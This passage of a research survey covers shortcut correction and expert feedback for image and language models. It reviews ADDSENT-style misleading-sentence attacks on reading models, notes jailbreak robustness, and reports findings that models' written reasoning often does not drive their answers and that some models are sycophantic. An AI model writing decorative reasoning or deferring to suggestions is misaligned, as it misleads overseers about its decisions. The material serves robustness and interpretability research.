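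Samuel Marks and colleagues used such features to repair a classifier in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They tested their method, SHIFT, on a language model that had to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the profession perfectly. SHIFT first finds the features that most influence the classifier's answers. A person then looks at the text that activates each feature and decides whether the feature is relevant to the task. The program switches off the irrelevant ones, such as a feature for feminine pronouns. Retraining the classifier with those features off improved it further, bringing its accuracy close to that of a classifier trained on data with men and women in both professions.

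SHIFT doesn't require examples that break the correlation, which would make it attractive for a dataset like the skin archive. But the researchers did the judging of features themselves, and anyone can recognise a feminine pronoun. A feature that is active on certain textures in tissue images would be much harder to judge, even for a pathologist. The experiment also tested robustness only to a shortcut that no longer held, and did not test robustness to attacks.

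Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, applies sparse autoencoders to image classifiers and makes the change permanent. The method weakens the weights in the final layer in proportion to how much a feature contributes to each unit:

$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij}\,\max\big(0,\; 1-\alpha|c_j|\big)$$

Here $w_{ij}$ connects unit $j$ to class $i$, $c_j$ is the feature's contribution to that unit, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. One photograph shows both a church and a golf ball, and the network labelled it "church". Weakening the church feature changed the label to "golf ball", which shows that the edit can control the network's output. But it also reduced the network's accuracy on churches in general to nearly zero, so it isn't a useful correction.

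Another of Flovik's examples is closer to a shortcut. One feature was active on towers, which appear in pictures of churches and of old column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected churches, which the network could also recognise by other features. An expert would want to know about such side effects before deciding whether to remove a feature. Flovik named these features from visualisations, without independent assessment.

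### Blocking a concept during training

Removing a feature from a finished model may come too late if other parts of the model have already adapted to it. Helena Casademunt and colleagues (2025) therefore remove unwanted concepts while the model is learning. Their method, concept ablation fine-tuning, addresses a problem in which a language model trained further on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, may also start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions.

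The researchers look for directions in the model's internal responses that might represent the unwanted behaviour, using a sparse autoencoder or a statistical method that finds the directions of greatest variation. They read text that strongly activates each direction and choose which directions to block. Throughout the extra training, they project these directions out of the model's internal responses. Strengthening a blocked concept then can't reduce the training error, so training doesn't push the model to learn it. After training, the model runs without the projection.

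This made harmful answers to unrelated questions much rarer, while the model still learned the task. As with SHIFT, the researchers were the judges, and the tests covered new kinds of questions but not deliberate attempts to trick the model.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start a step earlier, with the data. Developers often train language models on pairs of answers, one marked as preferred. The preferred answers may also be longer, more flattering or more cheerful, and the model then learns those traits too. They use a sparse autoencoder to find features that occur significantly more often in the preferred answers. Before training begins, users see these features and decide which ones the model should not learn.

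There are four ways to carry out that decision. Developers can remove the examples, or parts of them, in which the concept explains the preference. They can add an instruction that asks for the concept during training, so that the model attributes it to the instruction, and leave the instruction out later. They can strengthen the concept inside the model while it trains, which leaves it little reason to learn the concept itself. Or they can subtract the concept from the reward:

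$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y)$$

Here $r$ is the reward for giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $s$ measures how strongly the answer expresses the concept. Training multiplies an answer's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ limits how far the model may move from its starting point. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and cheerfulness adds one point of reward, training multiplies the probability of a cheerful answer relative to an equally good neutral one by $e^2$, or about 7.4. Subtracting the extra point from the reward removes this advantage.

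To test these methods, the researchers planted traits such as overconfidence and formality in 5% of the training data for Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model. The model picked up the traits, and all four methods generally reduced them substantially, though removing individual words from the training data was less reliable for diffuse traits. Nobody had to spot the traits, because the researchers had planted them.

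Bhalla and colleagues also found that training on Dolci, a widely used public set of preferences, made a model less robust to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safeguards. They report that their methods can strengthen safeguards if developers amplify the relevant concept instead of suppressing it. This is encouraging, but jailbreaks are a different kind of attack from imperceptible changes to an image, and the model was steered by its developers, not independent experts.

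### Letting other models choose the concepts

Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, dispense with human judges altogether. They work with vision transformers, a common type of image network. GPT-4o-mini proposes concepts for each class, such as "long beak" and "wings" for a bird, and an image-segmentation program finds them in the pictures. The union of these regions serves as a mask $S$. Training then rewards relevance $\Phi_p$ (the value of the network's heatmap at pixel $p$, between 0 and 1) inside the mask and penalises it outside:

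$$L_{\text{align}} = -\frac{\lambda_1}{|S|}\sum_{p\in S}\log\Phi_p \;-\; \frac{\lambda_2}{|\bar S|}\sum_{p\in\bar S}\log(1-\Phi_p)$$

$\bar S$ is the rest of the image. Another term keeps the network's predictions from drifting. The method used only 1,500 images, three from each of 500 ImageNet classes. For one of the networks, the table compares this method with the same training on masks of the whole object.

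| Test images | Original | Object masks | Concept masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81.5% | 80.3% | 82.6% |
| ImageNet-A | 16.1% | 24.1% | 26.1% |
| ObjectNet | 35.1% | 41.7% | 42.3% |

ObjectNet shows objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs that networks tend to get wrong, which its creators call natural adversarial examples. The gains are therefore evidence of robustness to distribution shift, not of resistance to attack. Across four networks, the gains on ImageNet-A were about as large for classes left out of the training (8.0 points) as for those included (7.3), so the method doesn't merely teach the network about particular objects.

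Elisha and colleagues also conclude that concept masks work better than object masks, but the evidence for this is weaker because their figures for the same network vary between comparisons. In a second experiment with the same starting accuracy, concept masks reached 24.1% on ImageNet-A, the same as object masks had reached in the first.

That second experiment tested each part of the loss by leaving it out. Removing the penalty on regions outside the mask lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A from 24.1% to 19.1%. Removing the reward for relevance inside the mask left ImageNet-A accuracy at 24.1% but lowered accuracy on paintings, cartoons and other renditions by about two points. For photographs with misleading surroundings, the benefit came almost entirely from marking what is irrelevant, which supports Ross and colleagues' 2017 choice to do so.

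## Using expert judgements of words and written reasoning

An expert can mark the words in a text that justify a decision, much as she would draw a mask on a photograph. Some language models can use these marks directly because they work in two stages. A selector picks words from the text, and a predictor makes its decision from those words alone. The selected words are a faithful explanation in one respect, since nothing the selector leaves out can influence the predictor, but they don't show how the predictor used the words it received.

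Developers can train both stages together with a loss like this:

$$L = \mathrm{CE}(\hat y, y) + \lambda_1\,\mathrm{CE}(\hat r, r) + \lambda_2\lVert\hat r\rVert$$

CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for wrong or low-confidence predictions. The first term compares the predicted answer $\hat y$ with the correct one. The second compares the selection $\hat r$, which is 1 for each word kept and 0 for each word dropped, with a person's marks $r$. The third keeps the selection short.

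A model like this might also resist an attacker who inserts misleading text, if the selector drops the inserted words. Two studies have tested whether human marks help it do so.

### A misleading sentence

In *Learning to Ignore Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) used ADDSENT, an attack that Robin Jia and Percy Liang proposed in 2017. It adds a sentence that resembles the question but has no bearing on the answer. For example, a model might have to check the claim that FC Bayern Munich was founded in 2000 against a passage about the club. A program swaps the names and numbers in the claim for similar ones and inserts the result, "DYNAMO Leverkusen Cologne was founded in 1998", at a random place in the passage. The change is easy to see, unlike faint noise added to a photograph.

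The researchers trained two standard language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on three reading tasks. In FEVER, the model decides whether a passage supports a claim. In MultiRC, it decides whether a proposed answer to a question is right, and in SQuAD, it finds the answer to a question in a passage. The FEVER and MultiRC datasets include people's markings of which words are relevant.

They compared these human marks with marks derived from the attack. The program that inserts the sentence can also label the inserted words "drop" and all the others "keep" without human input. The table shows accuracy without the attack, then with it.

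| Training | BERT, MultiRC | BERT, FEVER | RoBERTa, MultiRC | RoBERTa, FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.6% → 62.6% | 88.2% → 78.9% | 82.6% → 76.5% | 93.5% → 83.0% |
| Human marks | 70.0% → 64.4% | 88.0% → 76.7% | 84.0% → 74.9% | 94.1% → 85.7% |
| Attacked copies | 67.3% → 61.6% | 88.5% → 84.8% | 84.4% → 82.9% | 93.2% → 92.7% |
| Attacked copies and attack marks | 69.6% → 66.2% | 87.1% → 87.7% | 85.2% → 85.1% | 93.4% → 93.4% |
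| Attacked copies and human marks | 70.5% → 69.4% | 87.5% → 87.5% | 85.0% → 82.5% | 93.4% → 93.4% |

The models in the first and third rows have no selector. Those in the third were also trained on an attacked version of each passage, the text equivalent of adversarial training. Adding marks derived from the attack improved on this in every case, by 2.4 points on average when SQuAD is included. On SQuAD, where people had rewritten the attack sentences used in the test, BERT scored 62.8 under attack with ordinary training, 80.4 with attacked copies, and 83.1 with the attack marks as well.

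The successful labels came from a program. Human marks alone raised accuracy under attack in two of the four cases and lowered it in the other two. When combined with attacked copies, human marks did better than the attack marks in one case, clearly worse in another, and about the same in the other two.

This happened because the human marks trained the selector to keep the kind of sentence that the attacker writes. People mark the parts of a passage that concern the question, and the attack sentence appears to concern it. A selector trained only on human marks kept 60% to 92% of the words in the attack sentence, but only 8% to 18% of the other words.

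Training the selector on human marks did keep its selections short and easier to read. The selector trained on attack marks kept over 95% of the genuine text, so it worked well as a filter but explained little. But short selections sometimes leave out evidence. In a story about a girl who thanks each of her five friends with a card, the selector trained on human marks dropped the number of friends, and the model got the number of cards wrong.

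Zhang and colleagues tested only this one type of attack, and the defence needs to know its form in advance.

### Selectors that have never seen an attack

Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, inserted a similar misleading sentence at the beginning or end of the test passages and averaged the results. They didn't use the attack in training. Their main selector learned which words to keep, either from the task alone or from both the task and human marks. In the last two rows, it also learned to drop random Wikipedia sentences that a program had inserted into the training passages.

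| Model | FEVER | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the whole text | 90.7% → 77.9% | 70.7% → 63.0% |
| Reads the whole text, human marks | 91.9% → 77.1% | 71.5% → 64.0% |
| Selector | 87.8% → 82.6% | 65.4% → 63.6% |
| Selector, human marks | 90.2% → 81.4% | 68.7% → 63.7% |
| Selector, Wikipedia sentences | 87.6% → 87.0% | 65.8% → 65.5% |
| Selector, human marks and Wikipedia sentences | 90.0% → 86.1% | 70.3% → 65.7% |

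Human marks made the selector better at the ordinary task but made almost no difference to its accuracy under attack. Chen and colleagues conclude that the marks made the models less robust, because accuracy fell further under attack. That is a little harsh, since the fall was larger mainly because the models with human marks started higher. The random Wikipedia sentences, which took no human time, added 4 to 5 points under attack on FEVER and about 2 on MultiRC.

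Selecting words can also make a model less robust when no human has marked any words. When the task was to judge cleanliness from hotel reviews, inserting a misleading sentence reduced the selector's accuracy from 94.0% to 59.3%, while a model that read the whole text fell only from 99.5% to 79.3%. When the inserted sentence described a car as clean or dirty, the selector picked out the adjective 98.5% of the time. It had learned which words describe cleanliness but not that they must describe the hotel.

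An attacker may also want to change the explanation. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) reports that training on human marks makes the selected words easier to manipulate. An expert could then be checking words that the attacker chose.

In all this work, people marked what is relevant. The successful marks identified what the model should ignore, as did the masks of Ross and colleagues. People could also mark attack sentences, but only after someone has found them, and a program that generates such sentences for training already has their locations.

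### Marking each step of an argument

Modern language models can write out their reasoning before answering, which gives an expert more to judge than a few selected words. In step-level supervision, people mark each step of the reasoning as right or wrong. A second model, called a process reward model, learns to predict those marks. Developers then use its scores to choose between answers or to train the language model.

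The best-known early example is from OpenAI. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label the steps of GPT-4's solutions to competition mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral, up to the first mistake. They collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The reward model estimates the probability $p_i$ that each step is correct, and the score of a solution is the probability that all of them are:

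$$\text{score} = p_1\,p_2\cdots p_n$$

Four steps with a probability of 0.95 each give a score of 0.81. If the third step's probability is 0.10 and the others stay at 0.95, the score drops to 0.09.

For each test problem, GPT-4 generated up to 1,860 solutions and the reward model picked the one with the highest score. It picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 problems from MATH, a standard test at the time. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, choosing by step scores gave 72.9% correct answers, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models had different training data, but step labels also gave better results than final-answer labels in a smaller experiment that used the same data for both.

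Their way of choosing cases avoids the weakness of asking about cases where the model is uncertain. They showed people solutions that the reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, so each solution was sure to contain a mistake the model had missed. In a simulation with a large reward model as the labeller, this selection method made each label about 2.6 times as useful. The method needs an answer key, and it doesn't select solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

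People have since become less central to this work in mathematics. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a move towards labels that programs construct, and more recently towards formal proof checkers. Checkers can also mislabel steps. *LeanPRM* (2026) translates each step into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and marks it wrong if the translation fails. One mathematically sound step in its data got a "wrong" label because the translation gave a theorem's name in a form that the software didn't accept.

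### Doctors and lawyers as markers

Medicine has no proof checker, so specialists matter more. For *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 86 physicians from leading Chinese hospitals review reasoning about medical exam questions and case reports. Language models had inserted errors, such as an invented test result or a missing safety check, into sound arguments. The physicians corrected the labels marking which steps were wrong. The collection has 13,370 questions, each with a sound and a faulty argument.

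A reward model trained on physician-reviewed material from about half of the questions caught 76.7% of the faulty steps in the test set and raised a false alarm in 2.1% of the sound arguments. When trained on the same material without the physicians' review, it caught 70.1% and raised false alarms in 5.6%. This comparison is one of the clearest measurements of what specialists add, but it may slightly overstate their contribution, since physicians also reviewed the test labels and the model could have learned their conventions as well as their knowledge.

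However, the researchers accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models agreed with it, and they discarded 1,600 cases that failed this vote. These may include cases where the physicians had knowledge that the models lacked. The physicians also disagreed with one another. In a blinded sample, two physicians gave the same label to 84.7% of the steps.

The reward model was weakest at catching omissions, which are harder to notice than incorrect statements and are probably where a doctor's judgement is most valuable. It caught 97.5% of wrong numbers but only 68.8% of missing safety checks and 53.4% of missing prerequisites, such as a test that should have come before a conclusion.

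Better scoring of the written reasoning did little to improve the final answers. Zheng and colleagues had three other models write 64 answers to each question, then added up the scores of the arguments for each answer instead of counting votes. If three arguments for one diagnosis score 0.2 each and two arguments for another score 0.7 each, the second wins by 1.4 to 0.6. Adding up scores raised accuracy by only 0.24 to 1.10 points over an ordinary vote. Picking the single argument with the highest score was worse than voting in five of six tests.

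Specialists can save time by writing general criteria instead of marking every step. In *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026), five psychiatry experts wrote the criteria once. A reward model trained on 18,569 questions and answers based on psychiatry articles learned to apply them, then scored the answers of small language models during training. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for answers to the same question. If three answers get rewards of 1, 2 and 1, the average is 1.33, so the second has an advantage of 0.67 and the others −0.33. Training then makes the second answer more likely and the others less likely.

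On 1,737 difficult psychiatry questions, this raised the accuracy of a model with four billion parameters from 24.8% to 30.4%. A model twice as large reached 32.4%, slightly above the 30.9% scored by 300 medical students. But much of the gain came from reinforcement learning in general. Compared with a standard version of reinforcement learning, the method added about 2 to 3 points for the smaller model and 1 to 2 for the larger.

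The reward model's scores also matched clinicians' judgements more closely on style than on clinical accuracy. When the model and a panel of three clinicians each had a preference between two answers, they always agreed on which was clearer and agreed 97% of the time on which was better organised, but only 72% of the time on which was more clinically accurate. Training against such scores may therefore improve presentation more than psychiatric content. Still, clinicians found fewer clinical errors after training in 49% of the answers they compared, and more in 22%.

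In law, specialists have mostly built tests or checked automatic judges. For *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning and Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Effects in Large Language Models* (2025), seven legal scholars and students designed a template for legal arguments and reviewed the labels that a language model had filled in. The paper uses the resulting 59,771 step labels on 1,389 court decisions, about 43 per decision, to test models rather than train them.

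Legal models that learn from step scores tend to get those scores from other models. *LegalReasoner* (2025) builds its step labels automatically. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026) uses a language model as the judge, and three legal experts only check whether they agree with it. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators compare each step of a model's reasoning with the assessment of the European Court of Human Rights, but to evaluate the model rather than train it.

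### Helping people find the faulty step

All of this assumes that people can find the mistakes. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better display helps them do so. Each of 125 undergraduates received ten solutions to school mathematics problems. Nine of the solutions contained a planted error. One group read plain text. The others used interactive displays that showed the reasoning as highlighted text, lines of code or a graph of connected steps, along with coloured variables and a summary of the problem.

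| Display | Judged the solution correctly | Found the faulty step | Time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

The second column means little, because a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than any group did. Finding the faulty step is a better measure and is closer to the task in step-level supervision. On that measure, all three interactive displays were significantly better than plain text, and the graph was 19 points ahead. The differences in time between pairs of displays were not significant. The paper reports the same test statistic for all three measures, which is probably a copying error.

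The interactive displays differed from the plain text in several ways, so we can't tell whether the graph itself helped or the colours and summaries did. We also don't know how far the result applies to specialists. A school problem has four to seven steps and a clear chain of quantities, whereas a diagnosis may depend on weighing many findings together, which is harder to draw as a graph. Still, even students who had taken university mathematics missed a third of the planted errors in plain text, so developers shouldn't assume that experts have marked every error in a long argument.

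### When the answer doesn't depend on the reasoning

A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Suppose a model recognises an exam question, settles on the answer and then writes a justification. An expert marks one step of the justification as false, and training makes the model less likely to write that step. This training need not change how the model chooses its answer, and may only teach it to write better justifications.

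In the psychiatry experiment, clinicians rated the model's reasoning higher on all three criteria after training, even on questions it got wrong both before and after. The reasoning may have improved without reaching the right answer, or the model may only have explained the same mistake in better prose. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) found a similar mismatch without any such training. Reasoning was rated high quality in 91% of evaluations, while average accuracy was 56.3%.

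Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, measured the gap more directly. They changed a clinically meaningful detail in medical exam questions and checked whether the reasoning mentioned the change and whether the answer changed. In one example, they changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to ask about the chronic form. The model still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same answer. Across the 11 models whose reasoning the researchers could read, the reasoning didn't mention the change and the answer stayed the same in 72.9% of cases.

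Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found that the original answer was still defensible for 98.5% of them, so an unchanged answer is not necessarily wrong. The bigger worry is that the reasoning so often ignored the new detail. In further tests, damaging the written reasoning or not asking for any left accuracy essentially unchanged. The models were mostly small open ones, and two of them responded to the edits much more often than the rest.

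Stronger models vary greatly in how much their answers depend on individual reasoning steps. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed one sentence at a time from the written reasoning of 16 leading models and checked whether the answer changed. For a version of Claude Opus 4.6, it changed less than 2% of the time on 486 medical questions. For OpenAI's o4-mini, it changed 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks, but only 24% on medical questions. A low figure doesn't prove that the answer is independent of the reasoning, because the remaining sentences may contain the same information. But if deleting a step doesn't change the answer, correcting that step probably won't either.

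However, *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) changed small models' internal activity instead of their text and found that about three quarters of the stated steps did drive the answer. The tasks were simple artificial lookups, so the figure may not apply to a diagnosis. The same experiments showed that editing the text overstates how much a model depends on its reasoning, so even o4-mini's high scores may be inflated.

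This gap is a bigger problem when developers use step scores for training than when they use them only to choose between finished answers. Choosing only requires that bad steps accompany bad answers often enough, whatever produced either of them. Developers would do well to measure how much a model's answers depend on its steps before paying specialists to correct those steps. Asking the model to depend on them doesn't seem to help. When Basu and Chakraborty told one model to explain why each step was necessary, it wrote more steps, but the share that mattered rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

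### Manipulated prompts

There is little evidence that expert feedback on written reasoning makes a language model harder to manipulate. The gains in mathematics and psychiatry described above were on questions that nobody had tampered with. In the closest medical result, the reward model of Zheng and colleagues caught 95.5% of planted distractor steps, but those steps were in the reasoning it was checking. An attacker would more likely put a misleading sentence in the patient's notes, and the language model might then build an argument on it that looks sound.

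Making a model rely more on its reasoning could give attackers another way to manipulate it. Basu and Chakraborty found that the models whose answers depended most on their steps were also more prone to sycophancy, or going along with what a user suggests. *ASCENT* (2026), a benchmark for step-by-step diagnosis, reports that training on its data made a model more sensitive to the earlier diagnostic impressions in its prompt. This sensitivity is useful when the impressions are accurate, but it might make a false one planted by an attacker more damaging.

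It would not be hard to test this directly. Developers could train one model with physicians' step marks and another with marks from a program, then add an ADDSENT-style sentence to the case notes and compare how often each model changes its diagnosis. The experiments with marked words suggest including a third model, trained to ignore inserted sentences without expert help, because the model trained with physicians' marks would have to outperform it.

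## Testing whether the retrained model has changed

A network trained to produce better heatmaps will usually produce them, whether or not its decisions have changed. To check the decisions, developers have to alter the inputs and see how the network responds.

### A benchmark with three kinds of shortcut

In 2026, David Dembinsky, Adriano Lucieri and Andreas Dengel tested this directly in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. They pasted small pictures of clothing onto photographs and trained networks to recognise ten types of clothing. Each training set had one of three shortcuts: a coloured patch in the top left corner, a type of background, or a tint over the whole picture. The shortcut matched the clothing in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. In the main test set, the shortcut was still present but assigned at random, so it no longer helped to identify the clothing.

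Dembinsky and colleagues used a ResNet-18 trained from scratch and a pretrained vision transformer. They compared four training objectives that each use a mask of the clothing. *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) had earlier combined versions of all four for models that answer questions about pictures.

- Sufficiency trains the network to recognise the clothing on a plain background of average colour.
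- Uncertainty hides the clothing and trains the network to give all ten classes the same probability.
- Invariance penalises heatmap values outside the clothing.
- Alignment rewards heatmaps that match the clothing's outline.

Training on the clothing alone (sufficiency) raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. The two objectives that constrain heatmaps improved the heatmaps most, moving up to 14 points more of the heatmap's total onto the clothing, but they raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points.

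Sufficiency worked best against patches and strongly correlated backgrounds. It worked less well against tints, because a tint also covers the clothing and so remains when the background is removed. None of the objectives helped much where there was little or no shortcut to correct. Combining all four was not reliably better than using the best one. The vision transformer showed the same general pattern, with less room for improvement.

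The heatmap gains were clearest when the researchers computed the heatmaps with gradient-based methods, which the training had used, and weaker with LIME and two other methods that hide parts of the picture. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) found something similar on decoy digits. After training with the gradient penalty, a score for heatmap activity on the decoy fell from 23% to 0% for a gradient method, but only from 60% to 32% for LIME. Developers should therefore check heatmaps with a method the training did not use.

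The reported accuracy gains may be somewhat too high. Dembinsky and colleagues tried five penalty weights for each objective, chose the one with the highest accuracy on the test images with random shortcuts, and reported the gain on those same images. They write in an appendix that they tuned the weight on the validation set, which doesn't match the main text. Practitioners often have few or no such images. Delzer and Bender found that small minority groups in the validation data make this kind of choice unreliable. If a developer has only ten photographs of cancers with patches, a single photograph changes the accuracy on them by ten percentage points.

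### Testing the object and the shortcut separately

The benchmark also measures what each network can do with only part of the evidence. A foreground-only test shows the clothing on a plain background. A shortcut-only test shows the patch, background or tint without the clothing. The difference between the two accuracies is the foreground preference:

$$\Phi = A_{\text{foreground}} - A_{\text{shortcut}}$$

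Suppose a network recognises 40% of clothing items from the clothing alone and 90% from the patch alone, so its preference is −50 points. If retraining changes these figures to 60% and 50%, the preference rises to +10. If it instead changes them to 30% and 70%, the preference still rises, to −40, even though the network has become worse at recognising clothing. Uncertainty training often had this kind of effect, so developers need to check both accuracies as well as the difference between them.

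Before correction, the ResNet-18 networks did better with the patch alone than with the clothing alone, even when the patch had matched the clothing in only half of the training images. Sufficiency shifted the networks most clearly towards the clothing. This comparison favours sufficiency, though, because its training images look just like those in the foreground-only test. The test with random shortcuts is fairer because its images have ordinary backgrounds.

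These partial tests are useful for diagnosis but do not replace a test in which the shortcut fails. Ying and colleagues trained many networks and tried to use measurements made before a shift to predict each network's accuracy after it. Ordinary accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.863 with accuracy after the shift. Adding three measures of whether the network relied on the right regions, including one much like the foreground-only test, did not raise the correlation, which was then 0.852.

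### When behaviour improves but faithfulness falls

Dembinsky and colleagues also measured whether the heatmaps were faithful. A program removes pixels in steps, starting with those that the heatmap ranks as most important, and checks after each step whether the network still gives its original answer. It then repeats this starting with the least important pixels. If the heatmap is faithful, the answer should change early in the first run and late in the second. The score is

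$$\text{score} = \sum_{i} w_i\,(L_i-M_i), \qquad w_i = \Big(1-\frac{i-1}{n}\Big)^3$$

$M_i$ is 1 if the answer stays the same after $i$ steps of removing the most important pixels, and 0 if it changes. $L_i$ is defined the same way for the least important pixels. There are $n$ steps, and the weight $w_i$ makes the early ones count most.

With backgrounds that matched the clothing 95% of the time, sufficiency raised accuracy and foreground preference, but the faithfulness score fell for all six heatmap methods. With patches that matched equally often, the combined objective improved accuracy, foreground preference and the heatmaps' focus on the clothing, but faithfulness fell again. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training moved the heatmaps towards the clothing more than it moved the decisions, so the network still used the patch a little but the heatmaps showed less of that use.

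The formula suggests another possible reason. Suppose each step removes 5% of the pixels, and a network relies entirely on a patch that covers 5% of the picture. A perfect heatmap ranks the patch first, so the answer changes after one step and the score is about 5.5. Suppose another network relies entirely on clothing that covers 20% of the picture, and its answer doesn't change until the fourth step, when all the clothing is gone. A perfect heatmap then scores only about 2.9. The score can therefore fall simply because a network has switched from a small shortcut to a larger object.

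A high score doesn't prove that the reasons are sound either, since a heatmap can faithfully highlight a patch.

### Repeating the training with random feedback

Accuracy may improve after retraining for reasons other than the expert's feedback. Extra training, a penalty of any kind or additional images can also change a network. The simplest control is to repeat the retraining with random or deliberately wrong feedback. A program can move each marked area in a mask to a random place, or shuffle the expert's decisions to accept or reject counterfactuals. Woods and colleagues used this type of control in the lung X-ray experiment, adding images regardless of the annotator's judgement.

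*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) showed how much this control matters. The paper studied visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about a picture, such as "Is this food sweet?" Models often guess from the question alone. The VQA-CPv2 dataset exposes this guessing because the common answers differ between training and testing. For yes-or-no questions, "no" is more common in training and "yes" is more common in testing.

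Researchers retrained a model with HINT, which rewards sensitivity to regions people consider relevant, and with a similar method called self-critical reasoning. They then repeated the training for each method with the relevance scores reversed, and again with random scores.

| Feedback | HINT | Self-critical reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Reversed | 48.0% | 49.2% |
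| Random | 48.1% | 49.1% |

The gain of eight or nine points did not appear to depend on where people looked, since the differences between human, reversed and random feedback were not statistically significant.

The training weakened the model's habit of giving the common answers. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to 73.9% with HINT and human feedback. On yes-or-no test questions, accuracy rose from 41.1% to 65.2% with human feedback and to 66.9% with random feedback. Accuracy hardly changed on questions that did not ask for a number or a yes or no, where looking at the picture should help more.

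Shrestha and colleagues then got the same benefit without any marks by adding a loss term that pushes the score of every answer, including the correct one, towards zero. Applying it to 1% of the training data gave 48.9% accuracy. They recommend reporting training accuracy along with test accuracy, because a model that has learned to use the picture shouldn't get much worse on its training data.

### Replies to the negative result

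Ying and colleagues designed VisFIS partly in response and included the random control. The table shows accuracy after the common answers changed. "Random hiding" trains the model on pictures with randomly hidden parts, without marks.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Random hiding | VisFIS, correct marks | VisFIS, random marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-XAI | 36.8% | 39.1% | 43.8% | 33.3% |
| GQA | 31.8% | 31.7% | 34.9% | 29.9% |
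| VQA-HAT | 28.8% | 29.3% | 31.2% | 27.5% |

The content of the marks mattered here. But random marks made the model worse than ordinary training did, so comparing correct marks only with random ones would exaggerate the value of the correct marks. On CLEVR-XAI, correct marks beat random marks by 10.5 points but beat random hiding by 4.7. The fairest estimate of an expert's contribution is the lead over the best method that needs no expert. Only the VQA-HAT marks came directly from people, who had uncovered the parts of a blurred picture they needed to see, and the lead on that dataset was about two points.

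Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, blame the data for some of the earlier failures. These models receive a list of objects from a detector instead of the picture. If the detector misses a cow, training the model to attend to the cow's location can't help it answer a question about the cow. Only 30% of their training questions came with all the necessary information.

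The researchers added the missing information to the training data and tested on questions for which the detector had found everything. VisFIS then raised post-shift accuracy from 62.5% to 68.8%, compared with 43.2% to 44.1% under the usual conditions. HINT gained 1.6 points under the corrected conditions and lost 1.4 under the usual ones. Feedback can therefore help more than the first tests suggested, but developers who use an ordinary detector should still expect the smaller gains.

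The control also leads to different conclusions about different methods. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* compared random and correct masks on images of digits and clothing that contained decoy squares. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Method | Digits, random | Digits, correct | Clothing, random | Clothing, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
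| Gradient penalty | +3.3 | +19.9 | +1.4 | +31.1 |
| Altered copies, as in caipi | +0.3 | +20.0 | −1.2 | +29.4 |
| Contextual decomposition | +17.8 | +18.2 | +12.2 | +18.4 |
| Influence functions | −22.1 | +20.2 | −37.3 | +29.3 |

The gradient penalty and caipi clearly pass the test. The penalty based on contextual decomposition helped almost as much with random masks on the digits, so its success there is weak evidence that correct masks matter. Influence functions do depend on correct masks, but bad masks ruin the network.

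On skin lesions, none of the methods in that study raised accuracy above the 88.4% achieved with ordinary training, although the heatmaps moved away from the patches. The corrected heatmaps also showed that the network was using dark corners in the photographs, another possible shortcut.

### Heatmaps and accuracy on chest X-rays

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) found that better heatmaps and better accuracy often don't go together in medical images. They trained networks to detect enlarged hearts in X-rays from two sources. In training, 90% of the patients with enlarged hearts came from one source, and in the test 90% came from the other. In a second task, pneumonia was correlated with the direction from which the X-ray was taken, and this correlation was also reversed for the test.

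The masks for pneumonia were boxes around the relevant areas. For enlarged hearts, the researchers simply used a circle that excluded the edges of the picture. The table shows the AUC, where random guessing scores 0.5, and the overlap between heatmap and mask.

| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
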